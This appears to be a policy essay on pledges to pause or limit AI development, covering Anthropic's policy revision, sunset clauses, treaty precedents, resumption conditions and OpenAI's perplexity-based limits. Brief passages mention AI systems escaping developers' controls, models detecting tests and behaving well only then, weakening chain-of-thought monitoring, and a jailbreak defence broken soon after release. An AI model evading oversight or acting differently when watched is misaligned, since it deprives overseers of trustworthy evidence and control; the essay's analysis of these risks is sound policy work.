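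The model supports conditional pledges with real penalties. It gives less support for making pledges impossible to revise, because the developers in the model never learn anything that would be a good reason to change the terms. It also assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If an accident with an AI model could harm millions of other people, leaving alone the developers that openly take risks would look much less attractive, even at a low probability of disaster. The paper's analysis covers only pairs of developers in a short race, though its broad conclusions are expected to hold for larger groups.

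### The reaction to Anthropic's 2026 change

Anthropic's critics say the company let people believe that its Responsible Scaling Policy was much harder to change than it was. One of them, Oliver Habryka, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He had been asking about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, which he thought it had broken. The employees replied that this understanding had been vague at most, but that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

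Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly defended the policy, saying it was clear about when the company would pause. He thought there was a substantial chance that it would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 bettors put the chance near zero.

The critics object partly because people relied on the policy. They say some chose jobs because of it, and others tolerated Anthropic's continued AI development because the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short. Researchers also spent years on tests of dangerous capabilities whose results were meant to trigger such promises. One critic guessed that plans of this kind had absorbed about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety, though others thought he overstated the share.

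The critics also expect the change to make later pledges less credible, including those of other developers. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had made it harder for developers and governments to trust and coordinate with one another, and that he would now read its "commitments" as statements of intent. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that by September, Senator Bernie Sanders's office was dismissing the major companies' statements that they would pause, saying none had taken meaningful steps to back them up. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's revision damaged trust, because the office was promoting a bill and could also cite recent cases of AI systems escaping their developers' controls.

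Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had never made a voluntary pause a core goal. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself was consistent; his complaint is about what other employees said. Karnofsky also said he had seen few details about who had promised what, or who had made important plans as a result. The example he saw most often was a quotation from Hubinger. Hubinger says critics misread it, because he was describing the policy's limits and had not promised that they would never change.

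The written policy supports these replies, since Anthropic's board could always amend it. But if employees spoke as Habryka reports, the company gained trust by seeming to give up a power it had kept. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because much of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations.

Few of the critics argued that Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to withdraw the pledge early than to break it quietly later. But he insisted that a company should still face consequences for breaking a promise, even when it is right to break it. The two-developer example gives a reason to agree with him, since the follower has little incentive to hold back if the leader can drop its pledge without consequences whenever it has a good explanation.

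One participant in the debate suggested setting the penalty for breaking a pledge in advance. Anthropic would sell OpenAI an option to exchange two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic then broke its word and pulled ahead, Anthropic's shares should rise relative to OpenAI's, and OpenAI could use the option to take part of the gain. This resembles Schelling's bet, except that the penalty goes to the rival the pledge is meant to reassure, which would be unlikely to waive it without getting a lot in return.

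### Limits that are meant to be permanent

Most pause proposals assume that work will restart once somebody has made it safe. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks this assumption is wrong for superintelligence, by which he means highly superhuman, autonomous and general AI. He wants governments to manage powerful general-purpose models but prohibit a runaway to superintelligence.

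His main reason is that people could not control such a system. He compares people in that position to a fern trying to run General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern could not follow what the company was doing, let alone direct it. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by having each generation of AI align the next. In his analogy, the fern wins over a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but the fern's wishes would end up having almost no influence on General Motors.

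If this is right, a pledge against superintelligence should not contain a resumption condition. No developer could truly show that the system was controllable, so a developer could meet the condition only by passing a faulty test. A condition would also give developers a reason to keep working towards the forbidden system. Aguirre warns that once somebody has built an expensive system, there will be enormous pressure to use it, and others may steal it.

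Aguirre leaves open the possibility of lifting the prohibition. He thinks that the case against control only "approaches a mathematical fact", and he hopes that very different methods might one day produce AI with provable safety properties. Humanity may then choose to go further, once it has the necessary scientific understanding and institutions. But he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately. A company could not claim a right to proceed because it had passed a test written into an earlier pledge. Some details of the prohibition could also change. Aguirre would enforce it through hard caps on compute, and he accepts that the caps may have to fall as algorithms improve.

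In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The ban has no stated end, while the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and review processes, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that breaks either could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

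Because the bill has no resumption condition, much depends on how it defines what it bans. The summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a regulator read the definition broadly, the ban could cover a product already on the market, and its maker could not regain permission by showing that the product was safe.

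A permanent limit that proves mistaken would deprive people of any benefits superintelligence could have brought. Aguirre accepts this risk partly because he expects controllable AI tools to deliver much of what people want from the technology, including advances in medicine and science. He thinks building a system people cannot control would be worse, because they would have no way to reverse that decision.

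## Pledges that end on a fixed date

A permanent limit suits people who are sure the danger will last, but those who are less sure can give the pledge an end date. The developer then gives up its freedom for a known period and gets it back afterwards, unless someone extends the pledge.

### Why a date helps

A fixed end date, such as 31 December 2028, makes it easy to tell when a pledge has ended. If the pledge instead ended once the developer could monitor its models safely, experts could argue for years about whether that had happened. Even with a fixed date, outsiders need another way to check that the developer kept the pledge until then.

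A fixed term also makes a strict limit easier to accept. A developer that would refuse a permanent cap might still sign a two-year one, because if the cap turns out to be a mistake, it delays the developer's larger models by only about two years.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen describes a further advantage in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Supporters of a permanent law have to assemble a majority only once, and anyone who wants to repeal it must then assemble their own. Supporters of a temporary law have to win again at each renewal, by which time everyone should know more about how the law works. Gersen thinks legislators should by default prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks, since that is when they know least. Advanced AI seems to fit this description well.

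Renewals also have drawbacks. Another legal scholar, Rebecca Kysar, has argued that expiring tax provisions encourage lobbying, because interest groups must keep returning to legislators to protect them. A developer that wanted a cap to lapse could likewise lobby at each renewal.

### What happens when the date arrives

Suppose a two-year cap reaches its last day and nobody has done anything about it. Three rules are common:

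- **Lapse unless renewed.** The cap ends, because it has a sunset clause.
- **Continuation unless ended.** The cap stays, and the date is only a review trigger.
- **Automatic extension until a test is passed.** The cap stays until someone shows, for example, that the developer's monitoring works. The date is only the earliest day on which the cap can end.

Only a sunset clause keeps the full benefit of an end date that anyone can verify, because if a pledge extends automatically, people must again argue about whether a model or a safeguard is good enough. Four AI proposals show how much the wording of a pledge matters.

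| Proposal | End date | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | At least six months after the pause starts | Unstated | Unstated |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic | Training starts, unless Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days after it trains each frontier model | Anthropic | The wait ends |
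| Amodei's proposed statutory wait | 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model | A government agency, which may lengthen the wait | The wait ends |

### The six-month pause that never started

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols.

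More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some critics thought the letter's demands were too weak. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Others, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse, according to The Indian Express. Amodei did not sign either. He has since said that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

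No leading developer announced the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, and it later reported that Gemini outperformed GPT-4 on most of the tests it published. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November. If developers had paused on the day of the letter, the six months would have ended on 22 September, three days after Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

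The pause never began, so the episode shows little about how fixed terms end. It does suggest that a short term is not enough to win agreement when each company doubts that the others will stop. The words "at least" also left the end open, and the letter named nobody to decide when the pause was over. If developers had paused and the protocols had not been ready by September, some could have said that they had done their six months, and others that the work was unfinished.

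### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

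Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that the company says it has used the time to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fix more than 18,000 security issues and begin moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. But outsiders can't tell from this list how much work would be enough. If pretraining starts in January, they may not be able to tell whether the company met its standard or grew tired of waiting.

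Even the dates are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see the new run begin. It accepts that the company moved something, because the October prospectus told investors that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could easily confirm both dates. Without that confirmation, a calendar date loses much of its advantage, because the public cannot see whether training has started.

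Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use.

The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. The main weakness is the exemption, since much research could count as either safety or capability work. Tech Trenches notes that an evaluator could judge which category the work belongs in, but Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days or log which jobs use the new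 model.

### A wait set by statute

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The concern behind the proposal has some outside support. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

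The proposal would create a permanent rule that imposes a series of short waits, each ending automatically after a fixed number of days. The rule would be correctable because the agency could lengthen the waits. Congress would still have to decide whether the agency must ever review the number of days and whether it could also shorten them. There is no bill text or sponsor for the wait yet.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a wait using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In its forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use. If a company finished a new frontier model every two months, for example, a 60-day wait would mean its researchers always used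 the second-newest model, so they would work a little more slowly but never stop. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but this mechanism seems sound. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", and the wait alone looks unlikely to do so.

Some people consider the whole approach too timid. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Casar responded to the essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Freedom Bunker raises the opposite worry, that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any American company's lead.

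### How sunset clauses have worked in law

Legislators have used expiry dates for a long time, so there is a record to consult.

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977. Most state agencies come up for review about every 12 years, and an agency under review closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. Before the vote, a commission of legislators and members of the public, supported by its own staff, examines the agency and recommends changes. Most agencies survive review, often with changes, but since the system began Texas has abolished about 40 and merged or reorganised about 50 more.

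A deadline can also give someone leverage over unrelated matters, as happened under the Texas system in 2017. That year's regular session ended without a bill to continue five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held the bill back to force a special session on other measures he wanted. The threat worked because few people wanted to stop licensing doctors. The governor called the session, and legislators kept the agencies.

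In September 1994 Congress passed the assault weapons ban, which prohibited the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. The expiry date helped its supporters win enough votes to pass it. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but only as an amendment to another bill, which it then rejected. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed on 13 September 2004, before there was good evidence about whether it worked. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated it for the Justice Department, had found that it was still too early to judge firmly how the ban had affected gun crime, partly because so many older magazines remained in circulation.

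After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government wide surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It renewed the other two several times, together with a related power from 2004. The debate changed in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them the next day but ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

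The deadlines forced people to act, but their decisions often depended more on bargaining for votes than on new information. Texas comes closest to Gersen's ideal, probably because its commission has to study each agency before the vote. In the surveillance case, Congress made its most important correction after a leak gave it information it had lacked during earlier renewals. A sunset clause in an AI pledge would therefore work better with a review trigger some months before the expiry date and a reviewer who can demand the developer's records.

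### Two treaties with an end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, entered into force in March 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed that it last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up the nuclear option permanently, so the negotiators settled on 25 years. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not specify what would happen if they could not decide.

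In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The treaty's original fixed term had helped bring in states without nuclear weapons, and the end of that term gave them one chance to bargain. They obtained a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. States signed a test ban that year, but it has never entered into force. Because they had agreed to an indefinite term, the states that wanted disarmament could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty run out.

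New START, between the United States and Russia, had a firmer end date. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and gave each side until February 2018 to meet a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The parties could extend it by at most five years, and they extended it by the full five on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

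A majority of its parties could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas New START could be extended only once, with both parties' agreement, before a new agreement was needed. A compute cap between two rival states would be more like New START. If relations were bad when the cap expired, it would lapse even if both sides would have been better off keeping it. A term short enough for both to accept carries that risk.

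### Preparing for the end date

The most serious objection to a fixed term is that developers will spend it preparing for their next training run. They can buy chips, collect data and design the run, then start it on the day the pledge ends. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a version of this argument against pause proposals in 2023, warning that progress could be abrupt after a pause.

In an invented example, a developer can train a model of 10^26 FLOP (one unit) in January 2027, and the developer's computing power doubles every year. A cap of one unit applies from January 2027 until January 2029. The table gives the largest run the developer may start on each date.

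| Date | No cap | Cap, developer keeps buying chips | Cap, developer's chips frozen | Cap lifted in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January 2028 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January 2029 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2029 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4 |
| January 2030 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

If the developer keeps buying chips, the cap delays the two-unit model by a year but does not delay the four-unit model at all. The developer then jumps from one unit to four without studying any model in between, which may be more dangerous than growing steadily. Still, the cap gives safety researchers two years in which the largest models do not exist. How much they can do with that time depends on whether they can learn what they need from smaller models.

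The example probably overstates the jump, because a developer that cannot train larger models may earn less and buy fewer chips. If its computing power doubled only once in the two years, it would start a two-unit run in January 2029. But the chips that train models can also run them for customers, so a developer has good reason to keep buying chips during a pause.

Preparation also depends on the default rule, which determines whether the cap lapses unless renewed or continues unless ended. Suppose preparing costs $2 billion and brings in $5 billion if the cap ends on time, and nothing if it does not. The developer will prepare if it thinks the chance of expiry is above 40%, and it will expect that more often if the cap lapses by default. The sunset clause therefore makes the developer willing to sign but also more likely to stockpile.

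Similar things have happened with the laws and treaties described above. Gun manufacturers increased production before the 1994 ban took effect, and owners could lawfully keep and sell those guns. New START limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. After the treaty expired, each side could therefore load stored warheads onto existing missiles much faster than it could build new weapons. Even during a 14-day wait, researchers can write their experiments and then run them on the fifteenth day.

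One remedy is to release the cap in stages. In the last column of the table, it rises to two units in January 2029 and four in July, then ends in January 2030. By then the developer is back on its original path, but no step is larger than a doubling, and people have six months to examine each new size of model. Another option is to replace the schedule with a rule that, after the pledge ends, each run may use at most twice the compute of the developer's largest model that has been through testing, with at least six months between steps. Extra chips then add little to the first jump, though they still help the developer take every later step on time.

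The pledge can also limit preparation. Freezing the developer's stock of chips preserves the full two-year delay in the example, since the four-unit run does not start until January 2031, but this term is much harsher because it also limits what the company can sell. A milder version would let the developer buy chips to serve customers but forbid it to connect them into a cluster large enough for a bigger training run. Inspectors can find large data centres, but would find it much harder to detect a data set or a plan for a training run. Anthropic's transfer of senior capability researchers to safety work reduces this less visible preparation, provided they are still doing safety work when the delay ends.

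## Pledges that last until conditions are met

Raising a cap in stages shrinks the jump at the end of a fixed term, but the cap still rises on set dates, whether or not anyone has learned to control the larger models. A pledge with no end date can instead last until someone meets a resumption condition, such as showing that people can monitor the models safely.

### The case for evidence over the calendar

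Suppose developers accept a three-year cap because nobody can reliably monitor models above it. If researchers solve the monitoring problem in eighteen months, the cap lasts eighteen months longer than necessary. If they need five years, it ends two years too early. A resumption condition would, in principle, lift the cap when monitoring becomes reliable, without anyone having to guess how long the research will take.

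A condition also gives the developer more reason to do the research. Under a fixed term, it can train its next model on the same day however little it spends on monitoring, whereas a condition lets it train sooner if it finishes the monitoring sooner. The developer also has less reason to stockpile chips for a run it cannot schedule, though it can start buying once the condition looks close to being met.

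The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the conditions. A company that stands to earn billions if it does may find it cheaper to satisfy the wording of the conditions than their purpose. Opponents of the technology may dispute evidence that would persuade a neutral reader, and their task is easier because the halt continues until the dispute is settled.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

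On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms every human at nearly all mental tasks, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely" and under control, and the public strongly supports it. It has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

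The signatories did not say who would certify the scientific consensus. A panel of national academies or a survey of researchers could do it, but the result would depend on who was included. Many AI researchers work for the developers, and many safety specialists chose their field because they were already worried. The consensus must also be that development "will be done safely", and researchers might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that the company in the lead would use it. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising ways to address them. He thinks a survey now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though he expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent.

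Public support looks easier to certify because pollsters already measure something like it, although two American polls measured support for a restriction rather than for building superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll released by the institute in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams) reports a September 2026 Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. To lift the prohibition, somebody would have to show strong public support for building superintelligence, and the signatories chose no percentage, electorate or method. An American poll would also not measure opinion in the rest of the world, which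 would share the danger.

The words "not lifted before" set minimum conditions for lifting the prohibition, but would not oblige anyone to lift it if both were met. This lets people with different aims sign the same statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore said that creating superintelligent machines would be immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and a scientific consensus on safety would address only the danger.

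Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to the condition more than to the prohibition. In the exchange Mowshowitz describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said "never". He could not see how existing research would continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

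Tegmark's reply is a good defence of a public appeal, but a binding pledge needs the definitions, because a developer that thinks it has met the condition will want to know whom to ask. The pledge also needs a standard that somebody could meet. Mowshowitz, who signed the appeal, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

### Finke's four tests

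In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke tries to work out what a usable condition would look like. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute cap and asks when they should raise it. He looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified which facts would show that its purpose had been achieved and so bring it to an end. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

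He proposes four tests for a condition. It is accurate if it holds only when people have adequately dealt with the risks, even if companies are trying to satisfy it with as little effort as possible and others are trying to block it. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it holds and the evidence is trusted by all the parties. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. It has precedent if something like it has worked in earlier agreements.

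The tests conflict. The condition "Experts agree that AI is now safe" comes close to the real question but is hard to verify, whereas anyone can verify that a date has passed. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them, he assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would care more about the last three tests.

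| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the agreement | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
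| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke rates precedent for an agreement without a condition as low in his text but medium in his table. He grades the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but also notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm. One database he cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a few years without incidents under a cap would be weak evidence about the safety of models above it.

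A global AI project would let the parties jointly develop AI and decide how much to spend on safety. But if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

Progress in preparedness is the only type that Finke grades as highly accurate. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. He sketches several versions without recommending any of them. In one, a council of experts estimates the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The parties might reject the council's answer if they weighed unemployment against extinction differently or were more cautious. In other versions, researchers must prove mathematically that a system cannot produce harmful output, or explain its output through a complete list of the concepts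 it uses.

Another version would test whether a model resists jailbreaks. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had required only the first result, the parties would have raised the cap on the basis of a defence that soon failed.

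Since nobody yet knows how to write a good condition, Finke recommends deferring the task. The cap would apply for five years while the parties set up an organisation to draft the conditions for raising it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the draft after five years, they could agree to extend the cap for another two or end it. Finke bases this plan on the ozone treaties, in which states committed themselves mainly to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and accepted binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He would put the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

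A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outside state started to build one, a party could give notice immediately and be free of the cap by the time it was finished. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up.

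The plan's weak point is its default rule. Extending the cap requires agreement, so a state that wants to escape it can reject the draft conditions and then reject the extension. Finke says that the agreement should end after five years, which suggests that the cap would then lapse. If so, his plan would work as a sunset clause whenever the parties disagreed. He also mentions a variation in which a subset of the parties could approve the move to the next phase, so that no single state could block the conditions. The organisation might also write poor conditions, which is presumably why he gives this type no grade for accuracy.

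### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people, instead of a single condition that ends the pledge. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that applying such standards will take some judgement. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

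A series of limits, each with its own condition, reduces the harm from a mistaken decision to lift one. If the safeguards for one step turn out to be inadequate, developers will have built only a somewhat more capable model and can stop before the next step. With a single condition, the same mistake would remove every limit at once.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. One current method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They say that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. In an essay for OpenAI published eight days earlier, Pachocki predicts that the main methods of checking alignment will get worse and that models will more often recognise when they are being tested. This prediction is a good reason to put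 monitoring first, since much of the other evidence for safety depends on it. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The milestone would need a more exact definition, because a developer could build a "successor" before anyone knew whether it worked.

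### What perplexity measures

To set the limits, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The developer then averages over the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

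Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be.

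Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for a limit. A developer can measure it during training and stop before the model reaches the limit, whereas some dangerous abilities become apparent only later. It also falls when algorithms improve, so developers could not get around a perplexity limit by using compute more efficiently, as they can with a compute cap. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to build limits around.

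Scores from different laboratories are difficult to compare, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. Model A splits it into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 nats per token, or 200 nats in total. Model B splits it into 200 longer tokens and has an average loss of 0.95 nats per token, or 190 nats in total. Model B looks worse per token but predicts the whole text better. Dividing each total by the length of the text and converting nats to bits corrects for this, giving 0.289 bits per byte for model A and 0.274 for model B.

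Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, its test set. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case and suggested that laboratories might need to report bits per byte and use new test sets. Scores in bits per byte would still depend on the data, because a model does better on text that resembles its training material. OpenAI computes its published scores with internal code, which outsiders cannot normally use to check them.

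A larger problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes models more capable. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of the progress that followed. This is a strong reason to use perplexity only alongside tests of what the finished model can do.

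Equal steps along the scale would also not be equally cautious, because smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest possible score. Nobody knows what that score is, but it is above 0 because some real text is unpredictable. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI surpasses people, but the score doesn't compare models with people, so somebody would still have to decide which score was too far above human ability.

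### The whaling ban that outlasted its review

In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The vote met the required three-quarters majority, which any later change would also need. The members promised to keep the ban under review, based on the best scientific advice, and to assess its effects and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest.

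A background note by the International Whaling Commission gives two of the reasons for its ban on whaling. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to apply the existing catch rules, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could settle the uncertainty about whale numbers but not the disagreement among members.

Scientists spent over eight years developing a formula that calculates a safe catch from estimates of the whale population and records of past catches. The members accepted it in 1992 but kept the ban. They had agreed that an inspection and observation scheme must be in place before whaling resumed, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 in protest that the members had not adopted its work. The commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management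 Scheme* (2000) still listed the inspection scheme as unfinished, along with arrangements to keep total catches within the limits and the formal addition of the formula to the rules. The members never completed the package.

In 2006 the whaling commission's members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, far short of the three quarters needed to lift it. The catch limit is still zero, but it does not bind every member. Norway objected in time to avoid being bound and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Russia's objection still stands. Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling.

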